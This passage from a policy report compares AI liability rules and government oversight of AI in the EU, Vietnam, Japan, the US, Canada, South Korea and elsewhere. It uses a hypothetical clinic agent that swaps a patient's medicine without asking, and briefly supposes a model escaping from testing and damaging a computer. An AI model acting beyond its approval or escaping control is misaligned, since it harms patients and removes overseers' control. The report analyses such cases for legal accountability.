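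Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

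If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. National courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but the wording of an old statute may not allow it. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. If the clinic's agent had been on sale since 2025, the patient would probably have to argue under the old rules, which didn't clearly cover software.

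### The directive that the EU withdrew

The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a clinic that used a sound product carelessly. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI. A patient would still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault, but under certain conditions courts could have presumed that this fault caused the AI's harmful output.

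The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission also gave a more practical reason in its work programme, which was that it foresaw no agreement on the text.

In October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president argued in the European Parliament about whether to revive the withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and wanted a liability act that also covered the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act.

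Kokalari's answer is weak on compensation because the AI Act lets regulators fine a company but gives an injured person no right to compensation. It is stronger as a warning against adding more rules, since the Product Liability Directive will already cover many injuries. Van Sparrentak is right that testing leaves a gap. If a model escapes from a test and damages someone's computer, the new product liability rules may not apply, because the model has probably not reached the market or entered service.

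### Vietnam's rule that the deployer pays

Article 29 of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, which Việt Nam News has published in English, requires the deployer to compensate the injured party when a high-risk AI system causes damage despite being run in accordance with the regulations. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer or others if they have an agreement that provides for it.

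This is strict liability with two exceptions. The deployer owes nothing if the damage was entirely the injured party's intentional fault, or if it arose from an emergency or force majeure, meaning an event outside anyone's control. If a hacker takes over the system, the hacker must pay, and a deployer or provider that was at fault for letting the hacker in is jointly liable. Anyone who breaks the AI law and causes damage, including a vendor that neglects its duties, is separately liable under civil law.

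An earlier draft of Vietnam's AI law treated high-risk AI as a source of "extreme danger", a category that also includes power lines and explosives under Vietnamese law. Both providers and operators could be liable without fault under that draft, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. The final text puts this liability on the deployer alone.

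Vietnam's statute makes the deployer pay when an AI system causes harm. This is convenient for patients, who usually know which clinic treated them but not who built its software, but it is hard on a small clinic that bought its AI agent on standard terms. The clinic can use a contract to pass the liability back to the developer, whereas the British parliamentary committee discussed in the previous section complained that developers use contracts to pass liability to deployers.

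### The claim over the wrong medicine

The table covers the case where the agent is high-risk under Vietnamese law and a European vendor put it on the market after the new EU rules began to apply.

| Defendant | Japan | European Union | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Liable if careless | Liable if careless, under national law | Liable if careless |
| Clinic | Liable if careless, or as the nurse's employer | Usually the same, under national law | Liable even if it followed the rules |
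| Vendor | Liable if its design or instructions were careless | Liable if the agent was defective | Liable if it broke the law; may have to reimburse the clinic |
| Model developer | Liable if careless, which is hard to prove | Liable if the model was a defective component | Same as the vendor |

The claim against the nurse depends on what a careful nurse would have noticed. The line about equivalents was some warning that the agent might change a medicine, but the nurse never saw the order and may not have known that the agent could confuse similar names. If managers allowed five minutes to approve a plan for 60 patients, they are more at fault than the nurse. The patient has little reason to sue the nurse, because the clinic has more money and probably insurance.

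The clinic's position in Japan depends on whether its agent is assistive or substitutive. A person can easily order medicines for 60 patients, so the agent probably doesn't meet METI's test of necessity. If it doesn't, the clinic should have had somebody check the agent's orders, not just approve a plan. A chain of clinics with 10,000 orders a night has a better argument for leaving them to the agent, but a careful process would probably still stop for a human whenever the agent replaced one medicine with another. Either way, the clinic is likely to be liable.

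In the EU, the patient may do best to sue the vendor. An agent that exchanges an allergy medicine for a blood pressure medicine without asking seems clearly less safe than people are entitled to expect. The vendor could reply that it told clinics in its instructions to check every order. A court might then accept that the product was safe when used properly, though a vendor that sells an agent to save clinics work should expect some of them not to check. If the court finds a defect, the vendor must pay the patient in full despite the clinic's mistake, and can then try to recover a share from the clinic.

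A Japanese vendor has an easier defence. METI expects providers of assistive systems to explain the systems' limits, and thinks those that do will seldom be liable. The exception is a risk that users can't easily foresee or control, which may call for a safer design. The patient would argue that confusion between medicine names is such a risk, and the vendor would reply that any clinic knows about it.

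The model developer is the hardest to hold liable. Its model may have confused the two names, but the vendor chose to use it for medicines and could have checked each order against a list of approved substitutes. METI's study group didn't examine cases in which the developer, provider and user are three separate companies. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the vendor, but a general model that sometimes makes mistakes isn't necessarily defective. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the vendor had built its agent on such a model, the vendor would still be liable for the agent.

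### The moral crumple zone

The researcher M. C. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame for an automated system's failure falls on a human who had little control over the system. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although they had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions after years of relying on automation.

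METI's example of the delivery driver fits this idea only in part. The driver could see the road and turn back, so had a good deal of control. But the delivery company had set the tight schedule, and the AI company, whose system chose the road, would probably pay nothing. According to METI, if the delivery company had ordered its drivers always to follow the AI, the employees who gave that order might also be at fault.

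The nurse fits much better. The nurse couldn't see or stop the order, and didn't choose the agent or decide that one approval should cover 60 patients. Yet the nurse's name is on the approval, and if the clinic investigates, that will probably be the easiest fact to find.

Employers generally pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness, but the nurse could still lose a job or face a disciplinary hearing. Similarly, after Elaine Herzberg's death in the self-driving car crash, Uber, which was testing the car, settled with her relatives within two weeks, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They did charge the car's operator, who had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a car drive itself for long periods.

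Elish uses the term "crumple zone" for people, but a company can end up in a similar position. A Vietnamese clinic, for example, may have to pay for a fault in a model that it could neither inspect nor repair.

One argument for making deployers liable is that it gives them a reason to supervise well. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent, and a nurse spends a minute checking each of its 60 weekly orders, which costs about 1,500 euros a year in wages. Without the checks, the agent would injure one patient every 20 years at a cost of 100,000 euros, or an average of 5,000 euros a year. If the nurse catches 60 per cent of the dangerous orders, the checks reduce that average by 3,000 euros. The clinic therefore gains from the checks if it has to pay for injuries, but otherwise it saves 1,500 euros a year by skipping them.

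This is a good argument for making the clinic liable but a poor one for blaming the nurse, who can't hire a colleague, replace the agent or change which of its actions need approval. A nurse who fears personal blame may check more carefully, but may also reject good orders or refuse the job.

The argument also doesn't justify exempting the vendor from liability. If 500 clinics use the agent, the expected injuries cost 2.5 million euros a year, and checking every order costs the clinics 750,000 euros. The vendor could prevent most of the injuries by making the agent ask before it replaces one medicine with another, which might take a programmer a week. Clinics could push for this by switching to a safer agent, but a clinic that sees one injury every 20 years can hardly tell which one is safer. The vendor, with reports from all 500 clinics, would see about 25 a year. It has much more reason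 to act on them if some of the patients can sue it.

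## How governments supervise their own use of AI

A government can direct its own agencies without a new law, so it can act before an AI system hurts somebody, whereas the threat of a lawsuit usually affects a company only afterwards. Rules for public bodies are therefore often the most concrete part of a national plan, with named officials, deadlines in days and sometimes an order to switch off systems that don't comply.

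Suppose a US federal agency uses AI to score farmers' applications for emergency aid after a flood. Officials approve the applications with high scores and refuse most of those with low scores. This AI is high-impact under the US federal definition because its score is a principal basis for deciding who gets help from a government programme.

### The American procedure

M-25-21, the April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), gave each agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer. An agency can choose an existing official, such as its head of IT, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The officer must both promote AI within the agency and oversee its compliance with the rules. The largest agencies must also have a governance board with members from legal, privacy and civil rights offices.

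The Chief AI Officer maintains the agency's inventory, a list of its AI uses that the agency must update at least once a year and publish. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. For high-impact uses, agencies must also follow seven minimum practices:

- **Testing:** the agency tests the system before use, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If the vendor won't share its code, the agency can send the system queries and study the answers.
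- **Impact assessment:** the agency records the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
- **Monitoring:** staff keep looking for harmful effects and for changes in the system or its setting.
- **Training:** the people who operate the system receive regular training specific to it.
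- **Human oversight:** the agency provides oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
- **Appeal:** people whom a decision affects can get a timely human review and, when appropriate, challenge the result.
- **Feedback:** users and the public can comment on the system, where appropriate.

The signature is valuable because it ties responsibility to the decision to use the system. The nurse who approved the clinic's medicine orders had no part in that decision. But Vought also tells agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level". If the farm agency had a junior manager sign who couldn't refuse the project, the signature would mainly provide someone to blame.

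Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. They must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't comply. If the farm agency had to do this during a disaster, its officials would have to go back to reviewing 10,000 applications without scores, so it would have a strong reason to seek an exemption.

### Pilots and waivers

A pilot programme is exempt from the minimum practices if it is of limited scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt out when possible, and follow the practices where practicable. Vought gives no figures for "limited". A six-month trial in one state might cover 2,000 farmers, and a wrongful refusal would harm a farmer as much in a trial as in full use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 per cent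 of federal AI uses with a known status were pilots or not yet deployed, so the exemption could matter a good deal.

The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency publishes a summary of its reasons.

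The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum contained the same waiver test, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes this standard as more permissive than the earlier one. The paper is more accurate about what the Trump administration removed. Agencies no longer have a specific duty to tell the public about these systems in plain language, or to let people opt out of them once they are past the pilot stage. A farmer would struggle to appeal against an AI-assisted decision without knowing that AI was involved.

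M-25-21 still seems to be in force. OMB's list of memoranda in early July 2026 contained nothing that replaces it. The closest later document, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), concerns the language models that agencies buy and still refers to M-25-21's requirements. M-25-21 has never covered national security systems. In June 2026, President Trump urged national security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

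### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

In their 2025 inventories, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses, of which 445 were high-impact. According to Brookings, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risk. This suggests that agencies had left much of this work to the last few months before the deadline. The figure doesn't measure how many missed the deadline, because agencies compiled most of the inventories before it.

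FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Completed the compliance fields; retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
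| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance; had paused or ended uses that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Said safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | 2 | Retired a third use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met every requirement; reclassified a records system as not high-impact |
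| Energy | None of its previous two deployed uses | Reclassified both as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No update | Posted no new inventory and didn't answer FedScoop |

The duty to stop led several agencies to withdraw systems instead of running them without safeguards. But Homeland Security was among the silent agencies, and its officers use an app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. A false match could lead officers to detain the wrong person. A budget dispute had partly shut down the department for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept this as an excuse, because the department had known about the deadline for a year.

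Reclassifying a system is the easiest way to comply, and some of the changes look reasonable. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses included Microsoft's general office assistant, which most people probably use to write emails. Brookings found more worrying cases when it matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had downgraded 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of these, they explained that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. One of the downgraded tools sorts threats at FBI field offices. Even if an agent decides what to do about each threat, one that the tool ranks low may wait a long time. Eight other uses became high-impact.

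Agencies have hardly used waivers, and there is apparently no government-wide total. FedScoop describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department also classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver. This looks more like confusion than evasion. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". An agency that can reclassify a system or call it a pilot seldom needs a waiver.

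The amount of supervision also depends on an agency's resources. Langevin notes that Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, while the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still writing its procedure for waivers. The smaller agency has fewer people to protect offenders from a bad risk score, though offenders may need that protection as much as travellers do.

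### When an agency runs out of people

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". Rojas said that after cuts to staff and contractors, "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back.

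Rojas would let an agent run alone only if it had minimal privileges and a minimal role, and if the department had analysed its networks, separated them from the outside world with a buffer zone and set up continuous monitoring. Security would follow "zero trust" principles, meaning that the network checks every request, even one from inside.

These measures can stop an agent from deleting files, but not from making bad decisions within its permissions. The farm-aid system needs permission to read applications and write scores. With only those permissions, it could still score every farmer who rents land too low, and a network monitor would show only normal traffic.

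Rojas was describing one official's view, not department policy, and seems to have had mainly IT work in mind. M-25-21 requires oversight that suits a high-impact use, but doesn't require a person to approve each action. Supervising agents through limits and monitoring may therefore be lawful, and it is probably sensible for routine network maintenance, since reviewing every output takes many hours. For decisions about people, though, a staff shortage is a poor reason to drop review, because it also leaves fewer people to handle the appeals.

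Other officials at the conference disagreed or proposed different remedies. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favoured humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible. The National Nuclear Security Administration restricts its staff to specific models and monitors them continuously. The State Department trains new foreign service officers in how to use AI and how not to. Both agencies' measures can be combined with a human in the loop, but neither requires a person to review a particular decision.

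### Canada's four impact levels

Canada bases its requirements for human involvement on how much harm a decision can do. Its Treasury Board issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and last made major changes to it in June 2025. The directive covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so it applies even when an official makes the final decision. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives the system a score and assigns it one of four impact levels.

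| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person only |
| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | A person only |

A system that approves small advances to farmers might be at Level II. If a refusal could cause families to lose their farms, the system should be at Level III, and an official would have to make each final decision. Departments must also publish the assessment, tell people in advance that a system will be involved in the decision, and explain the result afterwards.

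This is clearer than the American test because departments know in advance when software may decide alone. Its weakness is that safeguards can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards has its risk score cut by 15 per cent. Level III starts just above 50 per cent, so a system that scores 55 falls to Level II, where that requirement does not apply. Safeguards do reduce risk, but some of the points are for consulting experts and protecting data, which cannot replace an official who can see that a farmer's file is wrong.

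Above that threshold, the directive's effectiveness also depends on how well the official reviews the case. Green found that people often fail to correct an algorithm's mistakes even when they formally make the final decision.

### Japan's government AI service

The Japanese government began rolling out GENAI, its in-house AI service, in May 2026, formally as a large trial. Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency to Start Generative AI Test in May* (2026) reports that full-scale use is due in fiscal 2027. Staff can choose from more than 40 applications, including tools that search past answers to parliament and sort thousands of public comments. Each ministry sets its own rules on which information staff may enter, up to the government's second level of confidentiality.

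Japan's government is now adding AI agents. In slides from September 2026, its Digital Agency planned to let staff build their own from about October. An official would describe a procedure in ordinary language, including the criteria, source documents and exceptions, and save it as a "skill". An agent could then carry it out in dozens or even hundreds of steps. Colleagues in other ministries could download the skill and change it. *Japan to Introduce Autonomous AI in 500 Central Government Tasks This Year* (Seo, 2026) summarises a report from the newspaper Nikkei that the government expected to use such AI for more than 500 tasks by the end of 2026, including drafting budget requests and handling applications.

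The second basic plan ordered rules for AI agents in public bodies, but these had apparently not appeared by September. The Digital Agency's slides mention "management rules" for agents without giving their content or a date. In the meantime, staff have a general principle of keeping a human in the loop, not accepting the AI's output as it stands, and being appropriately involved in the process. The Digital Agency also has a guideline on buying and using generative AI. In the first version, from May 2025, the agency told each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer. It consulted the public on the guideline in March and April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Agency opened consultation on guidelines for procurement and utilisation* (2026).

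A general principle is little help when an agent takes 200 steps to process an application and the official sees only the result. Sharing skills makes oversight harder. If an official in one ministry writes a skill that misreads land records, and officials in three others download it, the rules will have to specify whether its author, the other ministries or the Digital Agency should find the fault and warn everyone. It would have been better to decide this before opening the service, although the agency may also learn from a few months of use what the rules need to cover.

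### Who is named as accountable

The British government's AI Playbook of February 2025 gives departments ten principles, one of which is meaningful human control at the right stages. The playbook is guidance and creates no new post like the American Chief AI Officer. Departments keep the civil service's existing arrangement, in which a "senior responsible owner" is accountable for a project. Under a separate transparency standard, departments publish a record of their significant algorithmic tools, including the owner's job title.

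Australia started with one accountable official for each agency. The second version of its policy, in force since December 2025, adds an accountable owner for each AI use that meets certain criteria and a register of those uses. The register is internal, so an Australian farmer denied aid by an AI system could not look up who is accountable for that system.

Naming an owner for each system is better than relying on one officer for a whole agency. The Chief AI Officer at the US Department of Veterans Affairs must follow 90 deployed high-impact uses and can't know them all well. In Canada, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system is normally responsible for it. This person knows how a wrong decision affects an applicant and has the budget to hire someone to check.

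### Whether an agency can supervise itself

The farm agency benefits if its AI system processes 10,000 applications in a week. The same agency decides whether the system is high-impact, whether it counts as a pilot and whether to waive a safeguard, and then reports on its own compliance. The independent reviewer also works for the agency, and its Chief AI Officer is supposed to both promote AI and police its use. That officer will probably hear more complaints about delay than about a missing assessment. Even acting in good faith, such an agency could resolve most doubts in its own favour.

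The defence of letting agencies supervise themselves is that they do it partly in public. Brookings could count the 32 downgraded uses because agencies had published their inventories, and FedScoop could compare NASA's assurances with its inventory entry. Private companies seldom publish anything similar. Agencies also have inspectors general, who investigate from inside the government but independently of management. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, but in September 2026 its inspector general found that it needed to classify such uses better and needed an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had given large agencies 90 days to set up a board. In the same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a report finding that the tax agency had not yet assessed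 the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses.

Auditors can also examine agencies that don't publish inventories. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the Defense Department, which had 378 reported AI uses in February 2026. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, found that the office in charge of responsible AI had problems with staffing and with coordination across the department.

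These checks mostly find missing paperwork, and they find it late. An inspector general can establish that an agency never assessed a system but still not know whether the system treated anyone unfairly. Agencies report their own inventories, and an agency that posts nothing leaves nothing to compare. Records may also be missing, because the National Archives told agencies in 2026 that they needn't keep records of AI used for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). This exemption is sensible for tidying up an email, but if an official privately asked a chatbot which farmers seemed dishonest and also treated that as a convenience, an auditor might never find out.

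Appeals and courts deal with the decision itself. A farmer can't sue merely because the agency skipped its tests, since Vought states in a footnote to M-25-21 that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The farmer can still ask a court to overturn the refusal as arbitrary under ordinary administrative law, and an agency that can't explain a score will have trouble defending the refusal. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports the same worry about agencies that use AI to help write regulations.

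Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how slowly outside checks can work. From 2015 the government used a simple automated calculation, not modern AI, to claim that welfare recipients had been overpaid, and it removed most of the human checks. Many people complained and some won their appeals, but the scheme continued until 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had pursued more than 400,000 people. An official with the power to stop the scheme could have acted on the first successful appeals.

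The best argument for letting agencies supervise their own use of AI is speed, since their staff can see a problem months before an auditor or a judge does. That justifies leaving daily supervision to the agency, but not letting it grant its own exemptions. OMB already receives a report of every waiver within 30 days. It could instead approve waivers, large pilots and downgrades before they take effect. The workload would be manageable if future years brought a few dozen downgrades, like the 32 that Brookings found. An inspector general might be a stricter judge, since OMB is itself under orders to speed up the use of AI.

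## How regulators check companies and the most advanced models

A government can examine its own agencies' records, but it needs legal powers to investigate a company. For example, if a vendor's hiring software marks down applicants with career gaps, a regulator could demand the vendor's test results, visit its offices, or run the software on two CVs that differ only in the gap. The regulator could then order the vendor to correct the scores, fine the vendor, or block the software from sale.

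Orders, fines and blocking don't help much if the regulator never finds the fault. Demanding documents is the easiest way to look for it, but a vendor that never tested how its software treats career gaps has no results to hand over. An inspection could still reveal the fault if the regulator employs people who can test software. Regulators will hesitate to use blocking, their most drastic power, because careful employers would lose the software along with careless ones.

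### South Korea's ministry and its grace period

South Korea's science ministry has all five powers. According to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over Hasty Passage of AI Basic Act*, the ministry added the power to investigate, in Article 40 of the act, late in the process, at a subcommittee meeting in November 2024. It told lawmakers that the power was for problems such as deepfake crimes, but Article 40 is much broader. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* lists suspected breaches of the rules on notices and labels, the duties for high-impact AI, and the safety duties for the largest models as grounds for an investigation.

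Companies disliked this power more than almost anything else in the Act. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports a fear that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. The fear is believable for a company with five engineers, who might spend weeks assembling records instead of working on the product.

The fines are a much weaker deterrent. They are capped at 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), and for most duties the ministry can't impose one immediately. Shin & Kim list two breaches that can lead directly to a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on AI, and failing to appoint a local representative. For high-impact AI, Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that a company is fined only if it ignores a formal order to correct the breach. A vendor that never arranged human supervision could therefore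 avoid a fine by arranging it once ordered to.

The ministry's grace period on fines began in January 2026 and will last at least a year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, says the ministry will also generally defer investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Lawyers disagree on whether the ministry can still order corrections during this period. Shin & Kim include corrective orders in the grace period, while Eichen warns companies that the ministry keeps the authority to issue them. Their readings probably differ because the Act still gives the ministry this power but the ministry has said it will rarely use it.

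Deferring the investigations matters more than deferring the fines. Discrimination by a hiring tool might count as a human rights violation, which would allow an investigation. But someone would first have to show that the tool discriminates, and an investigation is the best way to find that out.

On 8 December 2026, ETNews reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, had asked the government to extend the grace period beyond January because the detailed standards weren't settled. This is a fair argument against fining anyone but a weak one against investigating, since visits to a few companies would show the ministry which standards they find unclear.

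The ministry may have few high-impact systems to inspect for now. Park reports that the ministry believes hardly any uses of AI qualify yet, apart from self-driving cars that need no human driver in at least some conditions, and that the rules are aimed at future risks.

### Human control over the most advanced models

Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws in software. A bank uses it to draft replies to customers, and an employee approves each reply. The employee can catch a wrong interest rate, and can stop the bank from using the model at all. But the employee can't know that someone in another country is using the same model to break into a hospital's network, so even perfect supervision at the bank wouldn't protect the hospital.

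The developer of an advanced AI model makes the decisions that could prevent harm. It decides whether to start training the model, whether to continue when tests reveal a dangerous ability, who may use the finished model, and when to withdraw it. It also decides whether to make the model openly available, which it can't undo. So for the most advanced models, human control means control over training and release. The developer has this control by default, and the state has as much of it as the law provides.

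Deployers can still help. The bank's employee may be the first to notice that the model has started behaving oddly, and a developer that hears this from fifty customers has good reason to investigate. But the employee can't retrain the model or withdraw it from other customers.

### South Korea's rules for the largest models

Under South Korea's Enforcement Decree, special safety duties apply when a system meets three criteria. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train it, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

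The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. According to Eichen, the ministry's guidelines add that the developer should look for risks in research, in past incidents and through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They also say that a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams should assess the risks every quarter, and that the developer should reassess each risk after reducing it to see whether the measure worked.

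The developer must also send its results to the ministry within three months of determining that the model meets the criteria. The deadline is one month if the developer discovers a new risk or changes the model in a way that increases risk.

Under the guidelines, safety incidents include a loss of control over the model, a major malfunction, a leak of personal information, and physical or social harm from the model's output. After learning of an incident, the developer should report it within 24 hours, describe its initial response within seven days, and report how it resolved the matter within 15 days.

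The 24-hour limit may not be legally binding. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarises the drafts of September 2025, in which a ministry notice gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. A notice ranks above the guidelines, so if the final notice also allows seven days, a developer that reports on the third day has ignored the ministry's advice without breaking a rule. In our example, an attacker with an AI model could do a lot of damage to other hospitals in those two extra days.

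A more basic problem is that the threshold of 10^26 operations may miss the models it was meant for. Park wrote in early 2026 that no South Korean model reached it and that only a few American ones probably did. Park wanted the government to reconsider the threshold because much of models' ability now comes from the computing power they use while answering, which it doesn't count. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. So a developer can apparently build one of the world's best models without having to give the ministry a safety report.

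The American think tank ITIF had already warned in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the Act's "blunt regulatory triggers" could misdirect oversight. Critics of heavy regulation and those who want more of it can agree on this point, because a trigger that misses the most capable models helps neither group.

The fine is also tiny next to the cost of training. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs two dollars an hour to rent, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about 139 million dollars, nearly 7,000 times the maximum fine. The ministry can also order a developer to suspend its service in South Korea, which would worry a developer with that budget much more than the fine.

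Nearly all the developers in question are foreign, so the ministry can't easily inspect their offices. A company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it had more than 1 trillion won in revenue the year before, 10 billion won in revenue from AI, or a million daily users in the country. The representative submits the safety results and serves as the ministry's local contact, but the engineers and training records are abroad.

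South Korea has restricted a foreign AI service, though under a different law. In February 2025, its privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese app DeepSeek because of possible breaches of privacy law, but this didn't remove the app from phones that already had it.

The National Assembly may widen the state's powers. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, which might solve the problem with the threshold. Another would require companies to set an AI agent's permissions in advance. But the draft from the ministry's own study group would keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum, according to ETNews.

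### Japan's guidance without fines

Under Article 16 of Japan's AI Act, the government gathers information about AI, analyses cases where improper use has infringed people's rights, and works out how to respond. It can then give companies guidance and advice. If someone used a developer's model to help attack a hospital, the Cabinet Office could ask the developer what had happened and suggest a fix. The developer is supposed to cooperate, but the Act has no penalty for refusing. Other laws, such as the privacy law, still apply.

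In the second basic plan, Japan's Cabinet Office promises to carry out these studies in a "more agile manner". It also wants the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters to collect information for the government on incidents, technical trends and test results. Ministries would use this information to review their own rules and the AI Act. The plan describes these reviews as voluntary too, although a minister whose ministry does nothing will have to explain that to the Prime Minister, who leads the headquarters.

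The plan expands the role of Japan's AI safety institute. Besides testing highly capable models for threats to national security, the institute is to develop ways of evaluating technical controls and of sharing information in a crisis. It can test a released model much as any customer can, but it needs the developer's consent to test one before release. A developer with a good model and a market in Japan will probably agree, but the institute would most like to test models from developers that refuse.

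This could still change. For example, the proposed working group on legal reform could recommend a duty to admit testers without copying the whole European system.

### The EU's AI Office and national authorities

In the European Union, national authorities check most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. According to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026), the AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on these models and impose sanctions took effect in August 2026.

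The amendments of July 2026 moved more work to the AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now has sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, and over those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. If an independent vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's model, a national authority checks the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the model company sells the hiring tool itself, the AI Office is responsible for both.

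This change is sensible because a single regulator with access to both the model and the scoring instructions can find out which one causes a penalty for career gaps. But one office in Brussels will have to watch some of the world's largest companies, whose products reach people in 27 countries.

The amendments also clarify how the AI Office can investigate these systems. It can request information and inspect remotely or on site, and it receives the companies' reports of serious incidents. When it establishes a breach, it can recover its costs from the company, so a long investigation of a rich company need not use up the office's budget.

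For general-purpose models, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold South Korea uses. It can also designate a model below the EU threshold on other grounds, which is valuable now that developers can do more with less computing power.

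The table compares powers under each jurisdiction's AI law. The last two EU entries are for general-purpose models.

| Power | South Korea | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Can compel a company to submit data | Can ask, with no penalty for refusal | Can request it, with fines behind the request |
| Inspect | Can enter offices and examine records | None | Remote and on-site inspections |
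| Order corrections | Yes | Guidance and advice only | Yes |
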